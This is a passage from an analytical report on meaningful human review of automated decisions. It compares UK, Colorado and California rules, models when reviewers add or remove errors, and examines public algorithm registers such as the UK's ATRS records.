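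The Act does not list what a reviewer must know or do, so the regulator's guidance matters. As Green records, the Information Commissioner's Office wrote in 2020 that a decision is not exempt from the rules "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". The Office expected reviewers to have the competence and authority to override a recommendation, and to weigh it against all other available information. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful. This power could settle hard cases quickly, but it allows a government to lower the standard without a new Act.

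### Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that "materially influences" decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and public benefits. An output meets this test if it is more than a de minimis (negligible) factor and it affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. A system can therefore be covered even when a person, such as a recruiter, makes every final choice.

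It is hard to know whether a score influenced somebody. In August 2026 the Colorado attorney general's office proposed two possible standards for when an output's influence is negligible, in the Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the stricter one, an output would be negligible only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental, even if other factors mattered more. Under the looser one, it could be negligible if independent factors played a significantly larger role. If a manager relies mostly on interviews and uses the score only to choose between candidates who interviewed equally well, the score would count under the stricter standard because it settles some cases. Under the looser one, the employer could argue that the interviews outweighed it. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) judged the looser standard easier for companies to satisfy. The office chose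 that standard for its October draft, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes their central provision. If a system produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the result. An employer who disagrees must produce evidence about the person who decided. By Staney's account, that evidence can show that the person:

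- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had the expertise to do it.

Evidence that the employer decided against the output also counts.

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

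The August draft applied the presumption only if the output was consistent with the final decision, a condition that does not appear in the adopted wording as Staney quotes it. Neither of the draft's two lists of rebuttal evidence mentioned time. Adding time is useful because an employer may find it easy to show that a recruiter had authority over 300 applications but hard to show that the recruiter had time to read them. Staney notes that companies bought these tools to get through candidates faster, and that the speed may now count against them.

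Under the stricter standard in the August draft, a company could have shown that the decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output. Such a record is better evidence of independence than notes written afterwards, because the score cannot yet have influenced the judgment. The looser standard's list left out this kind of evidence, but employers can still keep such records.

Colorado also uses human review as a remedy. If a covered system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must explain within 30 days what part the system played. The person may then ask for "meaningful human review". Under the Act's definition, the reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the available primary evidence. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its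 limits and the main factors behind it, and must not "default to the system output". Staney reports that the rules give the deployer 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review, and bar AI from assisting in it.

This is close to the definition that Green found missing, but the Act grants the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request. A company with many refusals and thin margins has the strongest reason to decline requests, and reviewers may also find the most errors there.

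Enforcement is uncertain. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 over the earlier Colorado law that this Act replaced. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended. According to Staney, a court order keeps it on hold until two weeks after the judge issues a decision, and the adopted rules had not yet become final in early December. The duties still begin on 1 January. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and companies will have 60 days to correct a violation. The presumption determines only whether the Act covers a system, not whether anyone discriminated.

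### California

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day but apply to far fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, explains that a system must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

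- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. According to National Law Review, their definition of covered technology includes even basic rule-based systems, such as credit scoring, if they influence important outcomes without real human review.

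California's rules protect fewer people than Colorado's, but they are stronger in some respects. A business covered by the rules must tell people about an automated decision system before using it and, with some exceptions, either let them opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Colorado gives no right to opt out.

### The tests compared

The table sets out what each law requires of the person. Entries marked "guidance" come from regulators' advice and not from the legal text.

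| Law | What triggers the duties | What the reviewer must know or consider | Authority | Time | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision without real human involvement | All relevant data (guidance) | To change the decision (guidance) | Not mentioned | The organisation, under its general duty to demonstrate compliance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A listed high-risk use, with or without a human decision-maker | The system's abilities and limits, its output, and automation bias | To disregard, override or reverse outputs, or stop the system | Not mentioned, unless "support" includes it | The provider documents the design, and the deployer keeps logs |
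| UK rules since February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | All available information (guidance) | To override (guidance) | Not mentioned | The organisation, as under the GDPR |
| Colorado, coverage | A score or similar output that the deployer reviewed before or while deciding | Substantial other information, with the expertise to assess it | To conduct their own review | Reasonably necessary time | The deployer, by rebutting the presumption |
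| Colorado, review on request | An adverse outcome and a request from the person affected | Primary evidence, and the output's purpose, limits and main factors | To approve, modify or override | 45 days to finish | The deployer, which must keep records for three years |
| California privacy rules | A significant decision without human involvement | How to use the output, and other relevant information | To make or change the decision | Not mentioned | No presumption like Colorado's |

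Every row of the table includes authority, probably because an organisation can establish it with a job description, but none mentions incentives. The badly run benefits office might therefore pass all these tests once its manager repaired the override and supplied the letters and enough time, even if the officer still received a bonus for emptying the queue.

### The incentive to add a person

A law that applies only when no person is involved gives organisations a reason to involve someone merely to avoid the law. Under such a law, the benefits office could avoid notices, explanations and appeals by having an officer approve each of its 10,000 decisions a year. At ten seconds per click, this would take about 28 hours. Reading each file for half an hour would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time employees. If the authorities cannot tell the two apart, the office can get the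 same exemption with less than one per cent of the work. Green warns that provisions like Article 22 may encourage superficial oversight in this way.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether human review is real. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. An employer who says recruiters consider the score along with everything else, and give it no special weight, has no duties under the law.

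In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and transparency notices from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their recruiters' involvement put the tools out of scope. Employers make that judgment themselves and need not publish it, so missing documents can mean compliance, evasion or ignorance of the law. The researchers call this result "null compliance".

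For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that unclear definitions had left employers, vendors and auditors to decide for themselves what New York City's law covered. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. None of this proves that employers added recruiters to escape the law. To show that, researchers would need to know how employers organised hiring before and after July 2023.

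Colorado's presumption addresses this problem because an employer can no longer avoid the law just by asserting that a recruiter made the decision. The August draft also covered outputs that screen which information reaches the decision-maker, so a manager who never sees the scores could still be using a covered system if the software had already removed most of the applicants. But the presumption gives employers an incentive to produce evidence of review. A vendor could easily add a box for recruiters to confirm that they read the whole file, but a ticked box would not show that they had read it.

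### The dispute over Colorado's presumption

Business groups opposed the presumption from the start. The trade association CCIA (2026) complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's, and wanted to exempt general-purpose AI tools whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* proposed a similar test based on whether the human has the practical ability and authority to override the system, not on how often they do so.

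The Chamber is right that the override rate is a poor test by itself, as it would be in any office with good software, but its alternative is too easy to pass. Poland's employment advisers, for instance, had authority they could not easily use. "Practical ability" might exclude such cases if regulators took the word "practical" seriously, but regulators would need evidence about workloads and management, much as Colorado now requires.

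Crenshaw objected mainly to the October draft's use of agreement between the output and the decision. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the machine would trigger the presumption, so Crenshaw thought the draft confused correlation with causation and penalised accuracy. Simple arithmetic supports part of this objection. If a program and an officer each judge 90% of claims correctly, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of claims and both wrong on 1%. They will therefore agree on 82% of claims without any influence, so agreement in a single case is weak evidence that the program influenced the officer.

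A presumption decides who must produce the evidence, so it does not need to be right in every case. Only the employer knows what the recruiter read and for how long, and a rejected candidate cannot find out. The adopted wording also seems to have removed agreement from the trigger without narrowing the presumption. A score now counts once the decision-maker has reviewed it, and the employer can show disagreement in its defence. Crenshaw had asked for the trigger to be replaced with a test based on authority, understanding and independent review.

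The Chamber's other proposals would have narrowed the law more. Crenshaw wanted to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by humans, such as eligibility thresholds, arguing that they exercise no discretion. That would exempt a program that applies an income limit, although such simple rules can also do serious harm. The Act requires the reviewer to be trained, have authority to override the output, consider primary evidence, understand the output and not defer to it by default. Crenshaw described the Act as requiring only the training and the authority to override.

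The privacy group EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, called the drafts a positive step but told the attorney general in October that many provisions would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed the same month, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what human reviewers considered. The two requests depend on each other. A claimant who knows that the office relied on a March payroll record can send proof of losing the job that month, and a record of the review would show whether the officer looked at it.

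## When a reviewer makes decisions better or worse

A reviewer with all the authority, training and time the law requires can still make decisions worse by overturning correct outputs. For example, the benefits office's program might correctly approve a claim, only for an officer to misread a letter and refuse it. Whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce depends on how well they spot errors, how readily they object, and how often the program is wrong.

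### Sensitivity and threshold

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe reviewers using signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study the limits of the senses, such as whether a listener can hear a tone in noise. For a reviewer, the signal is an error in the system's output. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias (or threshold), which is how much evidence of an error the reviewer needs before objecting.

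In signal detection theory, every file leaves the officer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, because a wrong refusal may come with a tidy file and a correct one with a confusing letter. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and at zero the officer is guessing. The officer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Because the groups overlap, no threshold avoids both missing wrong outputs and objecting to correct ones. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, point out that at a given sensitivity a person can miss fewer targets only by raising more false alarms.

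A manager needs to know whether the problem is officers' sensitivity (how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones) or their threshold for overriding, because the remedies differ. Giving officers the claimant's letters raises their sensitivity. Requiring them to write a report for every override raises only their threshold, so they overturn fewer correct outputs but let more wrong ones through. Training that only warns officers about automation bias may lower the threshold, so that they object to more outputs without getting better at identifying the wrong ones.

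Langer, Baum and Schlicker also count unfair outputs as errors. An office that does the same must first choose a standard of fairness, because two equally perceptive officers with different standards will disagree about which refusals are errors. Researchers have often explained judgments about discrimination in terms of sensitivity and bias, but *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) describes its measurements of the two as a first step beyond using the theory only conceptually.

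### The condition for fewer errors

Let e be the share of the program's outputs that are wrong, H the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Out of all outputs, the reviewer then corrects a share eH and spoils a share (1 − e)F. The share of errors after review is e − eH + (1 − e)F, which is lower than e only if

eH > (1 − e)F.

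Dividing both sides by eF gives H/F > (1 − e)/e. If the program is wrong 8% of the time, it produces 11.5 right outputs for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if officers are more than 11.5 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one.

Suppose the officers review all 10,000 of the year's decisions, 800 of which are wrong. They correct half of the wrong decisions (H = 50%) and wrongly change one in twenty of the right ones (F = 5%). Because far more decisions are right (9,200) than wrong, the officers create 460 errors while correcting 400, and the total rises from 800 to 860.

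Now suppose they see only the program's 1,000 least certain outputs, and 300 of these are wrong. With the same H and F, they correct 150 errors and spoil 35 of the 700 right outputs, so errors fall to 685. The officers do better than before because they no longer handle the 9,000 more certain outputs, where they would have corrected 250 errors and created 425. But nobody looks at the 500 errors among those 9,000. Selective review also needs a program whose uncertainty indicates which outputs are more likely to be wrong. If the 1,000 outputs were a random selection, only about 80 would be wrong, and review would do slightly more harm than good.

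Uncertain cases may also be harder for people, so H could be lower in those cases. In the example, review would still help if H were much lower, because with 35 spoiled outputs the officers need to correct only 36 of the 300 errors.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the hypothetical example of a medical program that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the doctors substitute their own judgment, unrelated to the program's, they correct 80% of its errors (H) but also overturn 20% of its correct diagnoses (F). The ratio of H to F is then 4, below the 9 needed, and accuracy drops from 90% to 80%. Less accurate doctors can still improve on the program, but only if they defer to it most of the time and know when not to.

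Some models of oversight leave out F. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies how to pay people who check AI output. It assumes that a reviewer either catches an error or accepts the output, so in its model accuracy is 1 − e(1 − H) and a reviewer can never do harm. For the benefits office with full review, this formula gives 400 errors instead of 860.

H also depends on whether reviewers act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI judge of teaching videos often recognised its errors but didn't change their own ratings. An officer who senses that a refusal is wrong but signs it anyway contributes nothing to H.

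### Why the override rate says so little

Under full review, the officers change 400 wrong outputs and 460 right ones, 860 in all, so their override rate is 8.6%. (The number of errors left is also 860, but only because H is exactly 50%.) Most of their changes are mistakes, but an outsider who knew that the program was wrong about 8% of the time might find the override rate reassuring, since the officers seem to change about as many decisions as need changing.

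The override rate, eH + (1 − e)F, is the sum of the two quantities that the inequality compares, so it cannot show which is larger. The table shows three teams with the same override rate on the same 10,000 decisions.

| Team | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error, with a few false alarms | 800 | 60 | 8.6% | 60 |
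| The officers in the example | 400 | 460 | 8.6% | 860 |
| Changes files at random | 69 | 791 | 8.6% | 1,522 |

The direction in which the override rate changes is also a poor guide, because errors can fall when it rises and when it drops. When the office switches to selective review, errors fall and the override rate more than doubles, to 18.5% of reviewed outputs. But the office could get a similar improvement with a lower override rate by having the officers review everything and object less often. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs, and the officers' H and F correspond to a d′ of about 1.6. With the threshold that minimises errors, they would correct about 203 wrong outputs and spoil about 97 right ones. Errors would fall to about 694, and the override rate to 3%.

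During long periods of monitoring, people detect fewer rare targets as time passes, and researchers have usually attributed this to falling sensitivity. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) object that a stricter threshold for reporting a target would also lower the detection rate. False alarms increase when sensitivity falls and decrease when the threshold rises, so they can distinguish the two explanations unless they were already rare at the start. Likewise, if officers override less on Friday afternoons, the office cannot tell from the override rate whether they are tired or more reluctant to object.

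*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two designs for AI advice can produce the same accuracy and the same rate of agreement with the system, yet lead people to use different decision thresholds and so make different kinds of error. In a benefits office, two teams might make the same number of errors, with one mostly wrongly refusing eligible people and the other mostly wrongly paying ineligible ones. The study found that expertise did not protect people from such shifts.

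To estimate H and F, an office has to know which outputs were right, including those its officers did not change. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists, which take few resources but may miss ineffective oversight, with tests of whether reviewers detect and correctly override bad outputs. These tests take many resources, and their results may not apply in another setting. In some cases, people also disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whether an employer's reviewer must accept the fairness standard chosen by the provider of a hiring system. Similarly, it is easier to check whether a claimant's income is within a limit than whether their hardship is exceptional, which may have no agreed answer.

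### Unequal costs

The inequality gives all errors equal weight, but a wrongful refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a wrongful payment costs the office some money. Lynn and colleagues give a general formula that weights each possible result by its probability and its value. For review, this means weighting each correction by the harm it prevents and each spoiled output by the harm it causes. Review is worthwhile if eH × (harm of leaving a wrong output) is greater than (1 − e)F × (harm of spoiling a right one).

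Suppose the rates from full review also hold when officers review only refusals. For every 400 wrongful refusals they correct, they also pay 460 people who are not eligible. Review then does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than 15% worse than a wrongful payment, and most people would probably accept that it is. If the officers instead review only payments, looking for fraud, each correct decision they overturn takes money from someone entitled to it, so the same rates look much worse.

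The best threshold for overriding an output also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If both errors are equally bad, an officer should override only when the output is more likely wrong than right. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the officer should overturn a refusal once the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in four. Telling officers this may not be enough. Lynn and colleagues report that people in experiments do not easily adapt their thresholds to the stated payoffs.

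### Limited time and rarer errors

With 500 hours a year for review, the officers could spend three minutes on each of the 10,000 decisions or half an hour on each of the 1,000 least certain. Half an hour is enough to phone a claimant, so selective review could raise H as well as e.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this kind of selection for food benefits in the United States. An AI system flags suspect cases, and the simulation assumes that 80% of the flags are real errors. If reviewers correct 60% of the real errors flagged, 17 jurisdictions reach the simulation's target by reviewing flagged cases alone. If reviewers correct all of them, 21 do. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors that the AI missed, raises these counts to 24 and 27. Poor review of flagged cases costs as much as good review because failed corrections still take up reviewers'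 time.

A more accurate program makes the condition harder to meet. If the program's error rate fell to 2%, reviewers would need to be 49 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. With H and F unchanged, the officers in the example would correct 100 errors and introduce 490 new ones.

In practice, H and F would probably both fall. In experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed more targets when targets were rarer, but also raised fewer false alarms. Raising the threshold in this way makes sense when all errors are equally bad, but it is a poor response when the rare errors do the most damage.

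A reviewer who finds nothing for days also has little motivation to keep looking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of getting reviewers to make any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. The proof generalises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes their similar result.

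### Reviewers who make the system's mistakes

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the human and the classifier separate sensitivities. It also matters whether they fail on the same cases. Suppose half of the program's 800 errors come from out-of-date payroll records, and the officers see only those records. They catch none of those 400 errors and half of the other 400, so H is 25% overall. Full review would then correct 200 errors and create 460, leaving 1,060. A test with invented claims would miss this problem if all the planted errors were of the kind officers can catch.

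Showing people the system's answer can produce the same overlap. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so the selection had worked well. But seeing the model's answers helped people mainly when the model was right, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

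Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. If three officers each catch 40% of wrong outputs independently, a majority vote will catch only 35%. The same thing happened in the image-labelling experiments when only 10% of images contained a target. Individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling their judgments raised the miss rate further. An office would catch more rare errors by reopening a file when any one officer objects, though this would also produce more false alarms.

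### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality leaves out the other things people want from review, such as accountability, dignity and a chance to appeal. To provide them through full review, the benefits office would have to accept 60 more wrong decisions a year, some of which would deny claimants payments the program had correctly granted. These advantages can also be illusory. In-Mind warns that patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even though the approval made it no more accurate.

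The inequality also treats e as fixed, but the EDPS fears that organisations with reviewers may test their software less thoroughly. Selective review removes 115 errors a year in the example, and weaker testing would cancel that gain if it raised the program's error rate from 8% to about 9.2%. But if the officers report their 150 corrections to the developers, who then fix the faulty rules behind them, the program will make fewer errors the following year, including among the 9,000 decisions that nobody reviews.

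## What public records say about oversight and how people respond

An outsider who wants to know whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce usually has to start with what the organisation publishes. The benefits office could state only that an officer reviews every refusal. It could explain how the review works, for example that two officers see the payroll data and the claimant's letters and spend about an hour on each refusal. Or it could report how well the review works, by checking a sample and publishing the share of wrong outputs that officers corrected and the share of right outputs that they made wrong. Only figures like these could show that review reduces errors, and few disclosure rules require them.

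### The UK's template

A public record is a published entry, usually in a register, that describes an automated decision system and its oversight. The UK's template for these records is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The government promised more openness about algorithms in its 2021–2023 action plan and launched the standard in November 2021, according to Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*.

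Central government has had to use the standard since February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. This can include a tool that only scores or sorts cases for an official, so the policy, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, gives departments no reason to add a person to the process just to avoid it.

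The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), last updated in May 2025, has two tiers. The first is a plain summary for the general public, and the second is for specialists such as journalists and academic researchers. Oversight belongs mainly in the second tier. The guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), divides the decision process into six fields:

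- Process integration: how the tool fits into the wider decision process and how much influence it has.
- Provided information: what the tool gives the decision-maker.
- Human decisions and review: what people decide, and how they check the tool.
- Frequency and scale of usage: how often staff use it and how many decisions it affects.
- Required training: what staff must learn before they use it.
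- Appeals and review: how an affected person can challenge a decision.

According to the guidance, the six fields together should take about 150 words, and a whole record should take three to five hours to write once the information is available. About 150 words is enough to describe a procedure but not to present much evidence about it.

The template has since changed. The early *Algorithmic transparency data standard* grouped integration, provided information and human decisions under "Oversight". The section is titled "Decision making Process" in records from early 2025 and "Deployment Context" in a record from December 2025. The later record also has five fields instead of six, because "provided information" no longer has its own field. A department can still explain what its reviewers see when it describes human review, but an omission is now harder to spot because it doesn't leave a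 field blank.

The guidance illustrates the fields with a fictional council that uses software to allocate about 3,000 secondary-school places a year. The software recommends a school for each child. It shows the case officer how each factor contributed and provides a map for checking distances. The admissions team "sense checks" the allocations, schools can review theirs, and a director approves the result before the council notifies families. Officers can override a recommendation. Families can appeal within two weeks, but are likely to succeed only if they show that the council applied its criteria incorrectly.

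According to the record, the council has an approval gate, an override and reconsideration on request, and its officers see reasons as well as results. But a "sense check" could mean reading every application or glancing at the map. Four officers spending a full week on it would have about three minutes per child.

Under model performance, the fictional council adds that it collects figures on overrides and successful appeals, but it does not give them. Officials who use the example as a template could reasonably conclude that mentioning such figures is enough.

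### Other registers and disclosure laws

*Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI website, describes a study of transparency practices that the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative, ran in 2024. Juan David Gutiérrez of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia led the study, which included case studies of Chile, the European Union and the UK. It examined why countries adopt these practices and how openness can prevent controversies and improve trust. The article argues that secrecy aggravated scandals such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, which generated false debts against people who had received benefits.

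Disclosing that a system exists might have helped in such cases, but it doesn't show whether the people overseeing the system do any good. The table compares the information about oversight requested under the main regimes.

| Regime | What organisations must record about oversight | Does it cover existence, workings or performance? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK standard | How staff review outputs, their training, and appeals | Workings | Anyone, except for withheld fields |
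| Dutch algorithm register | A description of human intervention | Workings, in as much detail as the organisation chooses | Anyone |
| Canada's directive | Whether people can override the system, and whether the department logs overrides | Existence and some workings | Anyone |
| US federal inventories | For high-impact uses, whether training, human oversight and appeals are in place | Mostly existence | Anyone, though defence and intelligence uses are largely left out |
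| New York State's law, as amended in 2025 | Mainly which systems agencies use | Existence of the system more than of its oversight | Anyone |
| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider's assessment of the oversight measures needed | Workings, as designed | Authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Oversight measures, in the instructions for use | Workings, as designed | Deployers |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | How certain deployers will carry out oversight | Workings, as planned | Authorities |
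| EU AI Act, Article 49 and Annex VIII | The provider's instructions, and public deployers' summaries of their impact assessments | Workings, partly in summary | Anyone, except for areas such as policing and migration |
| EU Digital Services Act | Error indicators for automated moderation, and how many complaints led to a reversal | Performance, in part | Anyone |

Canada's federal departments must publish an impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into service. The questionnaire covers whether the department will log overrides, but not how many there are. Departments must also publish information on how effective their systems are, but a system can meet its programme's goals, such as faster decisions, regardless of what its reviewers contribute. A separate federal register, opened in November 2025, gives shorter descriptions of about 400 AI systems.

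New York's law on automated decisions by state agencies, signed in December 2024, originally let agencies use certain systems only with meaningful human review and required them to publish impact assessments. Amendments in February 2025 shifted the law towards an inventory of the systems in use.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators receive fuller descriptions of human oversight than the public does. The provider of a high-risk system must explain, in a technical file for regulators, which measures people need to oversee the system as Article 14 requires. Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, describe how they will carry out oversight, and send the results to the authorities. The public bodies also publish a summary. Providers must normally add their instructions for use to the public database, so a claimant may be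 able to read how the provider intended an officer to review claims, but not how the officer's employer organised the work. Most of these duties will not apply until the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more evidence of performance, although it covers online platforms rather than benefits or jobs. Platforms above a certain size must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation. They must also report how many users complained about moderation decisions, the median time taken to decide complaints, and how many decisions they reversed. Staff must supervise the handling of complaints, so the reversals are evidence that people do change results.

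Reversals are still hard to interpret. Suppose the benefits office published the same figures, with 300 appeals against its 10,000 decisions and 120 successes. Appeals would have reversed 40% of the decisions challenged, or 1.2% of all decisions, yet 8% of the program's outputs in the running example are wrong. Most people with a wrong decision would never have appealed. Readers could still tell from the figures that the appeals officers were not approving every decision, which they could not learn from a description of the procedure.

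### What published records contain

Two British records show how departments fill in the template. *MOT Risk Rating*, published by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) in February 2025, describes software that helps officers choose which garages to inspect. The garages carry out the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test. The software looks for unusual patterns in test results and rates each tester and garage red, amber or green. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in December 2025, describes software that estimates the risk of fraud when someone asks for an advance on a first benefit payment. The department sends high-risk requests to an employee to approve or decline, which delays payment.

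| Record | Who reviews | What they see | Time per case | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School places (fictional) | The admissions team, schools and a director | The recommendation, the reasons and a map | Not given | Collected but not given |
| MOT risk rating | Vehicle examiners | The colour rating and other data, such as the date of the last visit | Not given | Not given |
| Benefit advances | A department employee | All available and relevant information, but not the risk score | Not given | Not given |

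The vehicle agency reports that about 150 officers use the ratings to oversee some 23,000 garages, a workload of roughly 150 garages each. The agency also names two risks, automation bias and the opposite tendency to distrust the machine too much, and says it gives examiners training and other information to counter both.

Other entries are incomplete. The agency answers "N/A" for both model performance and impact assessment. Under "appeals and review" it explains how examiners can report a rating they think is wrong, but not how a garage could challenge one. The agency limits the harm by using the ratings only to plan visits and basing disciplinary action on other evidence. It could fairly easily measure how far examiners depart from the ratings by comparing each month's ratings with the visits examiners made.

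The benefit record describes an unusually good safeguard. Employees do not see the risk score and are not told that the model generated a referral. The department also mixes in a control group of requests that the model did not select as high-risk. This makes a referral weaker evidence of fraud than if every referral came from the model, so employees have less reason to defer to it. The safeguard's strength depends on the size of the control group, which the record does not give. If only one referral in a hundred were a control, employees could safely assume that the model had selected any given request as high-risk.

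The department also compares requests the model selected with the control group to judge how well the model works. This comparison uses the employees' decisions as the standard, so it cannot measure how often the employees are wrong.

Two statements in the benefit record are hard to reconcile. DWP writes in the appeals section that a human makes all payment decisions, but in the section on model performance it compares delays for flagged requests with delays for those "approved automatically". The department may mean that a person decides every request the model flags, and that the model itself approves nothing. That would fit the rest of the record, but a claimant who read only the appeals section would believe that an employee looks at every request.

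In December 2024, the government press release *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions* announced 14 new records. It claimed that wherever civil servants use algorithmic tools for quicker decisions, the records show how "trained staff remain behind the ultimate decision-making process". That claim leaves out tools that answer the public directly, such as the chatbots and pension calculator among the 14 records, where no official checks each answer before a member of the public reads it.

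The two records above show that the statement would be wrong as a description of the register today, but they came later, so they cannot show that it was false when the government made it. Both mention people who make the final decision, but the benefit record has "N/A" under required training. In the same field, the vehicle agency refers to examiners' on-the-job training, and it mentions training on the tool itself only under risks. Neither record contains evidence that the staff make better decisions than the software would alone.

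Australian agencies publish statements about their overall use of AI instead of a record for each tool. An independent website, APS AI Tracker, tracks changes to these statements, partly through summaries written by AI models. According to the site's *Department of Home Affairs*, the department promised in its March 2026 statement that no AI system will make administrative decisions or take actions affecting individuals without human review. The site's *Department of Social Services* records a promise that a human checks all AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The industry department's statement, as reproduced in the site's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, rules out AI decisions that affect people or organisations "without human oversight".

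Promises this broad are hard to test, even if they are easy to remember. The Home Affairs statement also names SmartGate, the airport gates that compare travellers' faces with their passports. To test the promise there, someone would need to know whether an officer reviews every match, only the failed ones, or the system's results in general, since all three could be called human review. A British record at least covers a single tool, so a reader can ask who reviews its outputs and when.

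### Which systems have a record

The British register has grown quickly. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. The article on the OECD's website reported 125 in spring 2026, and *Document type*, an undated index page on the government's website, lists 155.

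By the end of 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March 2025. The Service overstates this result when it describes it as a full picture of how central government services use data and algorithms, because departments identified the tools themselves, the cut-off was nine months old, and the commitment left out arm's-length bodies, the agencies that carry out much of central government's work. A department that overlooked a scoring tool would still count as having published everything. Outsiders can't calculate the share of tools that have a record, because nobody has an independent list of the tools in use.

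Local councils are not required to publish records, although the government encourages them to, so the council in the guidance's example would have no duty to complete one. Camden Council has voluntarily published a record for a tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent.

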